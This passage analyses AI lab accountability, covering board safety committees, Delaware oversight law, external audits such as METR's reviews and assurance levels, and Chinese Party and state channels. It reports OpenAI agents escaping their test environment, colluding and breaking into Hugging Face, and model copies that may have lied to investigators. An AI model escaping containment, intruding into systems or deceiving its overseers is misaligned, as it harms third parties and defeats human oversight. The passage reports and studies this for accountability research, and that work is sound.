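Anthropic nevertheless had the highest overall score, 34%, against a median of 18% and a low of 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer. It scored 75% on another governance question, whether an executive has specific responsibility for risk, while the median company scored zero. A framework combining the labs' best governance scores would get 75%, so the labs could improve a good deal by copying one another.

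The scores measure what companies have written down, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this may not match practice. They also acknowledge that they checked for the presence of a commitment, not its quality, and that scoring involves judgement. A company could score 90% with a committee that never meets, or 10% with an alert, well-informed board that its framework does not mention. They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision.

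OpenAI's high score, for example, rests on its Preparedness Framework, which the company last updated in April 2025 and had not revised by September 2026. The framework describes the committee as it was before OpenAI split into a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation. It also predates the committee's power to order risk reductions, which the attorneys general secured later.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with a California law and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. The California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer breaks its own published framework. Not For Private Gain calls the new document narrower and weaker because it leaves out the older framework's promise to stop development at critical capability levels and applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases, not those it uses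 internally. If this criticism is right, the promises that carry a legal penalty are now the weaker ones.

### The legal duty to monitor safety

Directors may have to oversee safety even if no framework mentions them. Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are incorporated, requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to serious risks, and not to ignore its warnings. The duty dates from the 1996 *Caremark* decision, in which the judge called a claim that directors had breached it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win.

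Shareholders had little success suing directors for failing to oversee a company until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria in 2015, and three people died. Because Blue Bell made only ice cream, the Delaware Supreme Court called food safety "mission critical". The board had no committee for food safety, set aside no regular time to discuss it and did not require managers to report on it. Inspectors had found problems for years, but the board's minutes contained no evidence that directors had heard of them. The court let the lawsuit go ahead, rejecting the argument that the company's compliance with ordinary food regulations meant the board had a monitoring system.

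A lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to the complaint, Boeing's board had no committee for aircraft safety and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court let the shareholders' case proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Both the Blue Bell and Boeing rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so neither established that directors had breached their duty.

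The duty is easier to meet than these cases might suggest. In 2020, Russian hackers used SolarWinds software to break into its customers' systems, and shareholders sued the directors. The board had assigned cybersecurity to a committee, which had not reported to the full board on it for about two years. The Delaware court still dismissed the case in 2022, holding that poor reporting is not the same as bad faith and noting that the directors had not let the company break the law.

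A safety committee at an AI lab therefore protects its directors as well as the public. A court would probably treat model safety as mission critical for a company that sells little else, so directors with no committee and no regular reports would be exposed to shareholder claims. They would be fairly safe if a committee met and kept minutes, even if it did its job badly. SB 53 may strengthen shareholders' claims a little, because a lab that breaks its own framework now also breaks a law. No Delaware ruling has tested this against an AI developer's board. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so the Delaware cases do not bind its directors.

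Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf. People harmed by a model cannot, and neither can employees unless they own shares. To bring a separate claim that directors of a public benefit corporation failed to balance its public purpose against profit, shareholders must own at least 2% of the company, or $2 million in shares if it is listed. The attorneys general can also take OpenAI to court if it breaks its conditions.

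### Evidence from other companies' risk committees

Nobody has yet measured whether safety committees make AI labs safer, because there are hardly any to study. The closest evidence comes from banks, where regulators, investors and researchers can measure losses.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at large American banks. It combined the chief risk officer's rank and pay with the experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met. Banks that scored high before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and less exposure to extreme losses. But managers who were already cautious might have been more likely to hire a powerful risk officer, and the index does not show how much of the benefit came from the committee.

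Studies of committees alone are less encouraging. In *Voluntary risk management committee formation*, Hines and Peters (2015) found little evidence of short-term benefits from risk management committees that financial firms chose to set up. Firms may create such committees partly to reassure investors, much as private Chinese firms, according to Lin and Milhaupt, adopted Party clauses to reassure officials.

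Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee when it collapsed in March 2023, but it had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. The Federal Reserve's review found that managers had not given the board adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the board had not held them to account.

These findings concern banks, and the comparison with AI is loose because banks have decades of data on how loans go wrong, while directors of an AI lab must judge dangers that may not have occurred before. Still, the bank studies suggest that a committee helps most when a senior official with real authority supplies it with information. By Stelling and colleagues' scores, most AI developers had not committed to having such an official.

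### What directors get to see

The usual criticism of safety committees is that managers choose what the committees see. In the best-known example, Toner said in the same 2024 interview that OpenAI's directors had not known in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and had learned of it on Twitter. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's new board, responded by citing WilmerHale's finding that safety had not been behind the dismissal. That finding addressed why the old board acted, but not whether the directors had received the information they needed.

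The changes since then give OpenAI a better reply. Kolter attends the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors, and Christiano now attends too. According to Kolter's testimony, the committee has repeatedly sent managers back for more data, which suggests that it does not simply accept what they bring. When the Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it described him as prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions.

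But Kolter has a right only to the information that the company's directors receive, which helps only if managers have told those directors. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen evidence that the committee has its own staff. Its members are part-time. Taylor testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". Two directors who joined both boards in 2026 run companies that are large OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish how many people work for the committee and how managers told it about the summer's incidents.

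Anthropic's trustees own no shares, so they have no financial reason to ignore problems, and they can replace directors who do. But they depend on the company to tell them what its models can do. Some of Anthropic's critics have suggested that the trust employ its own technical expert, whom Anthropic could not dismiss.

A committee can also ask for evidence that managers did not write. The fullest independent account of the Hugging Face break-in came from outside evaluators, whom OpenAI let in afterwards.

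## External audits of Western labs

The word "audit" covers four kinds of outside assessment of Western labs. Testers try out a model shortly before its release. Reviewers judge a lab's safety practices and its reports on them. Certifiers check a lab against a published standard. After an incident, investigators work out what happened. The lab usually decides whether to allow any of these assessments.

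| | Who asks for it | Who pays | What the outsiders see | What the public sees | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | The lab, by agreement with a government institute or private evaluator | Taxpayers, donors or the lab | The model, for days or weeks | A summary, often the lab's own | The lab decides what to do |
| Review of safety practices | The lab | Donors or the lab | Internal reports, unreleased models, staff | The reviewer's findings, minus what the lab removes | Public criticism |
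| Certification | The lab, often because customers want it | The lab | Security rules, records, staff | The certificate, seldom the full report | No certificate until the lab fixes the fault |
| Investigation of an incident | The lab or a public authority | Donors, the lab or taxpayers | Records of the incident | A report, which the lab may redact | Anything from nothing to a lawsuit |

### Tests before release

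Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and the American one has much less, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Private evaluators are smaller. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, had 15 to 20. Several of the paper's authors work for such organisations, which would gain from more auditing, but the paper is frank about how limited the testing is.

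As of January 2026, most testers could only send a model questions and read its answers. They rarely got access more than a few weeks before launch, and sometimes had only days. Some labs changed the model during the test without telling the testers, or limited the number of questions so tightly that the work stalled. Labs also often declined to promise not to train on the test questions, and training on them would spoil them for later use. METR, Apollo and the government institutes sometimes got more access, such as a version of the model without its safeguards.

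Labs usually publish the results in the system card, a document released with a new model. Some cards name the testers, while others, often including Google DeepMind's, refer to outside testing without saying who did it.

None of these testers can stop a release. A clean result is also weak evidence of safety, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a minimum for what the model can do. Testing before release also misses any model that a lab uses only internally.

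### Reviews of risk reports

An external review starts from a document the lab has written. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models' dangers are low or under control, and METR has reviewed several of them. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. The reviewers read the unredacted report, so they could check whether the published version left out anything important.

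In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of another Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR criticized the survey's small sample and wording, and said that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, was milder. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. No rule obliges Anthropic to change anything when METR disagrees with it, but the criticism is public, and Anthropic would look careless if it repeated the fault in a later report.

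For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' reasoning. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR was allowed to publish, but they had no editorial control.

Anthropic went further in October. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and almost the same access as its own risk team, and kept no veto over publication of their risk analysis. The company could still remove non-public information, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic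 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Certification against a standard

Certification is the oldest and best organised type of external audit. Some leading labs hire auditors to check their information security against SOC 2, a set of criteria from the American accounting profession, or ISO 27001, an international standard. The lab chooses and pays the auditor, who examines its security rules, records and staff practices. Customers can usually read the full report only under a confidentiality agreement. A lab that fails may lose business customers who insist on the certificate.

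These standards cover matters such as passwords, access rights and backups. Brundage and colleagues found outside checks much less developed for problems specific to AI, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. No comparable certificate exists for the safety of a frontier model, partly because labs have not made claims precise enough to check. Their frameworks often set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk and describe safeguards vaguely.

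In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and because a lab's training may simply have taught its models to do well on the tests. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

### METR and the Hugging Face break-in

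In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills escaped their isolated environment, worked together and broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders investigated while OpenAI was still finding out what had happened, which makes this the best-documented case of an audit after an AI incident.

METR had just published a proposal for such investigations when OpenAI voluntarily entered an agreement with it on 29 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the investigators as Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and a contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models.

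The agreement set seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. METR concluded that the test had contributed, because by its designers' estimate 30% to 40% of its tasks could not be solved by the permitted method. OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July.

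The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set. They finished with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had shared. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

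The auditors could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The transcripts were far too long to read, so they left most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had also taken part in the break-in. METR found several mistakes in this analysis and could not rule out that the copies had lied. It spot-checked their work but admits that it had to take much of it on trust.

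METR published its report on 26 August. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages after hearing from OpenAI.

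METR says in a footnote that it was aware while editing that a harsh report might discourage other labs from inviting investigators in. This affected some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions. Unlike air accident investigators, METR needs the goodwill of the companies it investigates to get access.

The scope was probably a bigger limitation than the editing. METR asked about the agents, not the people in charge of them. The review period included the days in late June and early July when OpenAI staff noticed warning signs and carried on, but the scope excluded whether the safeguards had worked. It also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies, the causes in training, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder reported that METR's idea of a full investigation includes tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and could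 take weeks or months.

### California's lawsuit

California now wants a court to consider questions close to those METR left out. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, began investigating OpenAI after the attack and sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta described it as one of "80 known incidents", which would make it part of a pattern.

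In the suit, Bonta argues that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which made it a public nuisance, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

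OpenAI is using the outside investigation in its defence. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the incident, and listed independent reports among the steps it had taken. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab had identified. METR's report supports the claim that OpenAI was open about what its agents did. It does not assess whether the safeguards were adequate beforehand, because METR agreed not to look at that.

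California also has powers that METR lacked. In a lawsuit, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, so the state may learn what managers knew in June. But the lawsuit could take years, while METR reported within a month. Audits and lawsuits could work well together if investigators establish the basic facts early and a court later decides who was responsible. But a lab may be slower to call in an auditor if it expects the findings to reach a prosecutor.

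### What the law requires

Neither California nor New York requires labs to undergo outside audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. A lab that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

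SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Labs may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

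New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law and also leaves outside assessment voluntary. It sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, who have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union goes further, but through a voluntary code. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them against attack, but developers can do this themselves. The Act's code of practice commits signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators, including after a model is on the market. They are exempt if they cannot find qualified evaluators or if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe. Brundage and colleagues note that signing creates a presumption that a company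 complies with the Act. Most leading American developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers. These are the strongest powers in any of the three laws, because a lab cannot decline an evaluation.

At the federal level in the United States, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Each company can still choose which ones.

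### Four levels of assurance

An "audit" of an AI lab can be anything from three people testing a chatbot for two weeks to a team spending a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how far they can trust an audit. Each level assumes less good faith from the lab than the one below it.

| Level | Length and access | What it could catch | What it could miss |
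|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; the model and a few internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities, glaring gaps in safeguards | Anything the lab conceals |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial view inside models, safety documents, interviews | Sloppiness, selective reporting of good results | Hidden training runs, skilled fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; all models, any record or decision | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception |
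| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves | Deliberate cheating, even on a small scale | Evasion methods nobody has thought of |

At the first level, an auditor mostly relies on what the lab says. At the second, the auditor repeats a sample of the lab's own tests and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. The fourth level draws on arms control and is intended for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would take the other's word.

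In January 2026 they thought only the first level was achievable. They thought the second could be possible by the middle of the year and gave very uncertain dates in 2027 for the others. They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second for the most advanced. A first-level audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. METR's six days at OpenAI used $400,000 of computing alone, so the lower estimate may be too low for incidents involving many agents.

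The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can still give a wrong picture of the lab. In the Hugging Face attack, about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so even the most careful test of its next public model would have missed them.

METR's work at Anthropic has second-level access, and arguably more, but its first results came after weeks rather than months. The levels fit a standing audit better than an investigation of a single event. The third level also requires funding from someone other than the audited company, which METR already gets from its donors.

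### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from Gujarat, in western India, where factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Factories used to choose and pay these firms themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when they no longer do.

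They worked with the state's pollution regulator and all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, most of them textile plants. A lottery left about half under the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the real cost of the work.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat the measurements after a random 20% of visits, without warning.
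- In the second year, they paid the more accurate auditors more.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many fell suspiciously just below it. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit (then roughly $500), but *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) puts the cost of a proper audit at a typical textile plant at about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

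The reform made auditors 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts.

Gujarat already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports. These rules were not enough while each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

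The researchers introduced all four changes together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. In a second part of the project, doubling government inspections from two to four a year brought more citations but, in early results, no significant fall in pollution. The researchers attribute this to penalties being several steps away from the inspection. The better audits therefore probably worked because plants expected the regulator to act on them.

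### How labs choose and pay their assessors

AI labs choose their own assessors, as Gujarat's plants did, but they don't always pay them. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluation organisations are funded by fees from labs and by donations. METR is funded by donations, although labs give it free access to their models. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. This removes the most obvious problem in Gujarat, where auditors could lose customers by reporting honestly.

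An evaluator that takes no fee still has reason not to offend a lab, because it may lose access to the lab's next model. An organisation that exists to study frontier models has little other work. METR took no fee, and its footnote about the OpenAI report is direct evidence of this pressure.

Anthropic has also brought in Accenture, a large consulting firm, as an evaluator. Firms that sell a client other services may also be tempted to go easy on it to keep that business. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning $27 million from consulting for Enron and $25 million from auditing it.

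Copying the Gujarat reform for AI would be difficult. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation. Many specialise in one danger, so assigning auditors by lottery might send biologists to assess a model's hacking ability. Pollution auditors also had a legal limit and instruments to measure emissions, so an independent engineer could repeat a measurement a week later and show that the auditor was wrong. Two competent, honest evaluators can disagree about whether an AI model has crossed a warning threshold.

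Central payment and spot checks would be easier to copy. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry, but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence. They also want a non-profit body, working to government-approved standards, to audit the auditors. The evidence from India favours that idea, since repeat measurements were part of the package that worked.

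### Secrecy

Labs say they limit what outsiders see or publish mainly because some details would help criminals or hostile states and others would help competitors. Anthropic describes information about its computing power and training as commercially sensitive. It told METR that the redactions in the November assessment were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is also a safety argument, because a faster race could leave every lab less time to be careful. But the lab decides what is too dangerous to publish, even though it has the most to gain from withholding information.

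An auditor that works for several labs could also carry secrets from one to another or lose them to hackers. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material restricted to a small group inside the organisation. In March 2026 thieves stole a METR key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill, and in May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR (2026) believes neither incident exposed anything sensitive, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. A lab could reasonably cite either incident as grounds for caution.

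Letting auditors work inside the lab on its own machines solves part of the confidentiality problem, because the data never leaves. Brundage and colleagues suggest adopting a practice from company takeovers, in which a small isolated team reads a rival's secrets under strict rules. They would also give the full report to the lab's board, which at OpenAI would include the safety committee, and publish a shorter version. Software that lets an evaluator test a model without seeing it, and hides the tests from the lab, has worked in trials with Anthropic and the British institute, though only on small systems. If a lab refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors may.

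Cotra argues that more of the evidence should be made public, because the field cannot develop safety standards if people must rely on the judgement of a few evaluators with privileged access. METR's November assessment of Anthropic supports her argument. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to weigh it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so other experts can see where the gaps are, but they cannot check whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

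## The channels compared on the same accountability questions

The table answers the eight questions for each channel. D means a law, a company filing, sworn testimony or a published study documents the answer. I means the answer is an inference from the rules or from practice at other kinds of company. U means no public evidence settles the point.

The evidence for each column comes from a different group of companies. The Party committee column covers private firms, mostly internet platforms, and the golden share column covers only internet platforms. The champion platform column covers the 15 companies that the science ministry named. An answer marked D in these three columns may therefore not hold at DeepSeek or Zhipu. The board column describes OpenAI, because no other leading Western lab has a committee of directors with a publicly stated power over releases. The audit column covers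 several Western labs.

| | Party committee | Golden share | Champion platform | Board safety committee | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it answer to? | The Party body above it (D) | The state investor, often tied to the CAC (D) | The science ministry, through the province (D) | The nonprofit's board, with two attorneys general watching (D) | The auditor's funders, and the lab that grants access (I) |
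| Is it independent of managers? | Rarely; a manager is usually the secretary (D) | Yes, but other directors can outvote the state's (D) | The ministry is, but companies evaluate themselves (D) | Partly; most members also sit on the company's board (D) | Partly; the lab chooses the auditor (D) |
| What can it see? | Whether it sees model tests (U) | The subsidiary's board papers (I) | A yearly report and "important matters" (D) | Safety briefings and what the company's directors receive (D) | Anything from a model's answers to internal records (D) |
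| What can it stop? | Nothing, formally (D) | Content decisions and some financing, at Weibo (D) | The platform, but not a model (D) | A release (D) | Nothing (D) |
| What must it publish? | Nothing about its work (D) | The terms, if the company is listed (D) | Nothing (D) | Nothing about its decisions (I) | Whatever the agreement allows (D) |
| Who can contest it? | Party members, inside the Party (D) | Most contracts are private (U) | Nobody; the rules have no appeal (D) | Shareholders and attorneys general, in court (D) | The lab, by disputing the findings (I) |
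| What sanctions back it? | Party discipline, for members only (D) | Trouble with the CAC (I) | Loss of the title (D) | A delayed release or new directors (D) | Bad publicity or no certificate (D) |
| Which harms does it cover? | Content, staff and legal compliance (D) | Mainly content (D) | Mostly research and growth (D) | All safety and security matters (D) | The dangers named in the agreement (D) |

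### Where the answers differ most

Only OpenAI's committee can formally halt a model on safety grounds. Among Chinese developers, state-owned firms such as China Mobile come closest, because their Party committees discuss major decisions before the board votes. *From Party Policy to Law* (Zeng, 2026) describes China as the only jurisdiction whose national law lets the main political party take part directly in corporate governance without owning shares. Each firm decides whether a model release counts as a major decision, and no public case shows a carrier's Party committee ruling on a release.

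The Chinese channels look stronger when the agencies behind them are included. A Party secretary at a private internet firm often reports to the official who runs the local cyberspace administration. *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (von Carnap, 2025) reports that the CAC usually exercises the rights that come with golden shares. It lists confirmed cases at Tencent, Kuaishou, ByteDance, Weibo and Alibaba, though nobody has a complete count. If a director's objection fails, the CAC can still have the app removed from every Chinese app store.

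The CAC and other regulators also deal with companies directly. Von Carnap counts 11,159 formal interviews in 2024, up from 8,608 in 2022, in which officials pressed companies to comply. Officials also hold confidential meetings, known as "tea chats", that appear in no statistics. Private evaluators in the West are not backed by an agency of this kind.

The two groups differ even more in what outsiders can do. A Californian who doubts OpenAI's safety claims can read METR's report, and the state's attorney general can demand documents in court. Someone in Hangzhou with the same doubts about a local developer cannot find out whether its Party committee has ever discussed safety, and has no institution to complain to about the committee.

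### A weapons warning a week before release

Suppose a private Chinese company has a Party committee and a national champion platform, and the state holds a golden share in the subsidiary that runs its chatbot. A week before the company plans to add a new model to the chatbot and publish the weights, its own biologists find that the model gives a beginner serious help towards a biological weapon. The chief executive wants to go ahead anyway. No such case is on record, so what follows is inferred from the rules and known practice.

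The Party secretary would probably learn of the result through their management job, since most secretaries at large internet firms are senior managers. The committee might also hear of it through a member whose job involves risk. At CVTE, an electronics maker, the Party committee member in charge of discipline is also the company's head of risk control. If the secretary is a junior employee, the committee might never find out.

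The Party secretary could not block the release in that role. He could argue with the chief executive as a colleague, or tell the Internet Sector Party Committee above him. That committee's head could then use his other job at the cyberspace administration to delay the chatbot. Delaying the release of the weights would be harder, because registration covers public services, not the models behind them. No known rule makes the secretary report a dangerous test result, and he would risk his career by doing so. If he kept quiet, nobody outside the company would learn of the problem. If he spoke up and the company ignored him, only Party members who had disobeyed an instruction would face Party discipline.

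The state's director would learn of the result only if it reached the subsidiary's board, and companies do not normally put individual test results before a board. If it did, he could object, but the other two directors could outvote him. If the company had agreed to a veto over content decisions, as Weibo's subsidiary did, the CAC could try to argue that instructions for a weapon are content. That argument might work for the chatbot, but publishing the weights looks more like a product decision. The state investor would know about the problem but the public would not, and any punishment would have to come from the CAC as a regulator.

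The national champion platform would play almost no part. The company must report to the science ministry every year and promptly tell it about "important matters", but it could decide that an internal test result was not one. The ministry could close the platform months later, but by then anyone could have downloaded the model.

Now suppose the same thing happens at a Western lab with OpenAI's arrangements. Managers brief the safety committee on the evaluations for each major release, so the briefing should include the result. The committee could order a delay, and OpenAI's committee has formally asked for two. The briefing is the weak point, because a manager might describe the result as preliminary, or the biologists might finish their report the day after the meeting. If managers went ahead despite the order, the nonprofit could remove the company's directors and the attorneys general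 could go to court. The public would probably hear nothing until the system card came out, and might never hear about a problem the company had fixed by then.

Google DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's 2025 policy would leave the decision with the company's own staff.

External evaluators might find the problem themselves if the lab had invited them to test for it. Labs do hire biology specialists. In 2023, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to examine whether its systems could speed up work on biological weapons, according to *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026).

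Albert Ziegler leads a team at the security company XBOW that tests unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), which reports an article by the American broadcaster CNBC, he says that testers have no veto but can make sure the company knows the facts when it decides. A government institute could also warn its own government. A private evaluator that the lab ignored could publish its criticism as far as the agreement allowed, probably after the release and without the biological details.

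### The same week with a political problem

Now suppose the Chinese company's test shows the model freely criticising Xi Jinping. The company has failed to meet the minimum refusal rate of 95%. Hadfield and Clark note that the standards also require a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. An official at the provincial cyberspace administration would therefore expect to see this result, but would have no form for the biological one.

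The Party secretary would also know what to do, because moderating content is a familiar job for Party organisations in internet firms. During two recent Party congresses, a team guided by NetEase's Party committee made more than 200 suggestions about news and advertising on the company's services. According to Ma, the Party institutions above these committees are mainly concerned with preventing speech that endangers the Party's rule. At Weibo, the golden share's veto would plainly apply. The company would very likely fix the model before anybody used a formal power, because the CAC could keep the chatbot off the market.

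The science ministry's platform would still matter least, though its rule about a "negative effect on society" would fit a model that insulted the leadership better than one that failed a biology test.

The public would learn only that the service had appeared on the register. But outsiders can test the finished product. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests using politically sensitive images and describes AI safety in China as a form of political control.

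At the Western lab, the result could easily stay within the product team. A safety committee might not regard a chatbot's opinion of a president as a safety matter, and evaluators who test for hacking or biology would not look for it. Users and journalists would find out after the release. Few people in the West would want a safety committee to stop a model for criticising a politician, so the lack of a report through this channel mostly reflects its different purpose.

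In the Chinese company, the same people handled both the political problem and the biological risk through the same reporting lines. They handled the political problem better because it had a test, a pass mark and an official whose job was to enforce them. The technical guidance mentions the biological risk but provides none of these.

A Chinese cyberspace official who heard that a chatbot could help make a weapon would still have every reason to act. In September 2026 the minister of state security named six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). By July, regulators had also begun work on a state-led safety benchmark for large models, whose concerns include data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). If that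 benchmark includes biological weapons, the Chinese company's first case could end much more like its second.

### The case for the Party's presence

Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic see internal Party organisations as a key difference between China and the West. They argue that these organisations give the party-state "direct visibility" into AI companies and perhaps a growing say in what they develop. Western governments have to respect the boundaries of private firms, while Chinese officials can intervene directly. Hadfield and Clark also suggest that Chinese officials can intervene faster, citing how quickly China has written detailed technical rules for some kinds of AI.

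Visibility into labs would be very valuable, since Western regulators usually depend on what labs tell them. A Party member on a safety team could tell an outside body about a bad result within hours, without waiting for a subpoena or an auditor's contract. Chinese regulators have also acted quickly. They stopped Ant's share sale ten days after Jack Ma's speech, whereas California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack.

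The evidence that the Chinese state can act quickly is stronger than the evidence that it can see inside AI companies, and little of it involves Party committees. The CAC and a national standards body wrote the AI rules, and financial regulators halted Ant's share sale. Hadfield and Clark show that the Party has a structure through which it could see inside AI companies, but they give no example of the Party learning something important about a model that way.

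The DeepSeek and Moonshot inquiry reflects poorly on the structure, because the CAC opened it only after an American competitor reported that users' requests were reaching Claude. If the Party could see directly into these companies, either nobody saw the problem or nobody thought it worth acting on. Officials may have known privately.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge a dissenting view that China's AI rules mainly placate the industry and give the public little real protection. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how an AI treaty could fail, cites a 2025 report that describes enforcement campaigns by the CAC and the science ministry as "selective and uneven". The government's ability to act quickly therefore does not ensure that it acts on the right cases.

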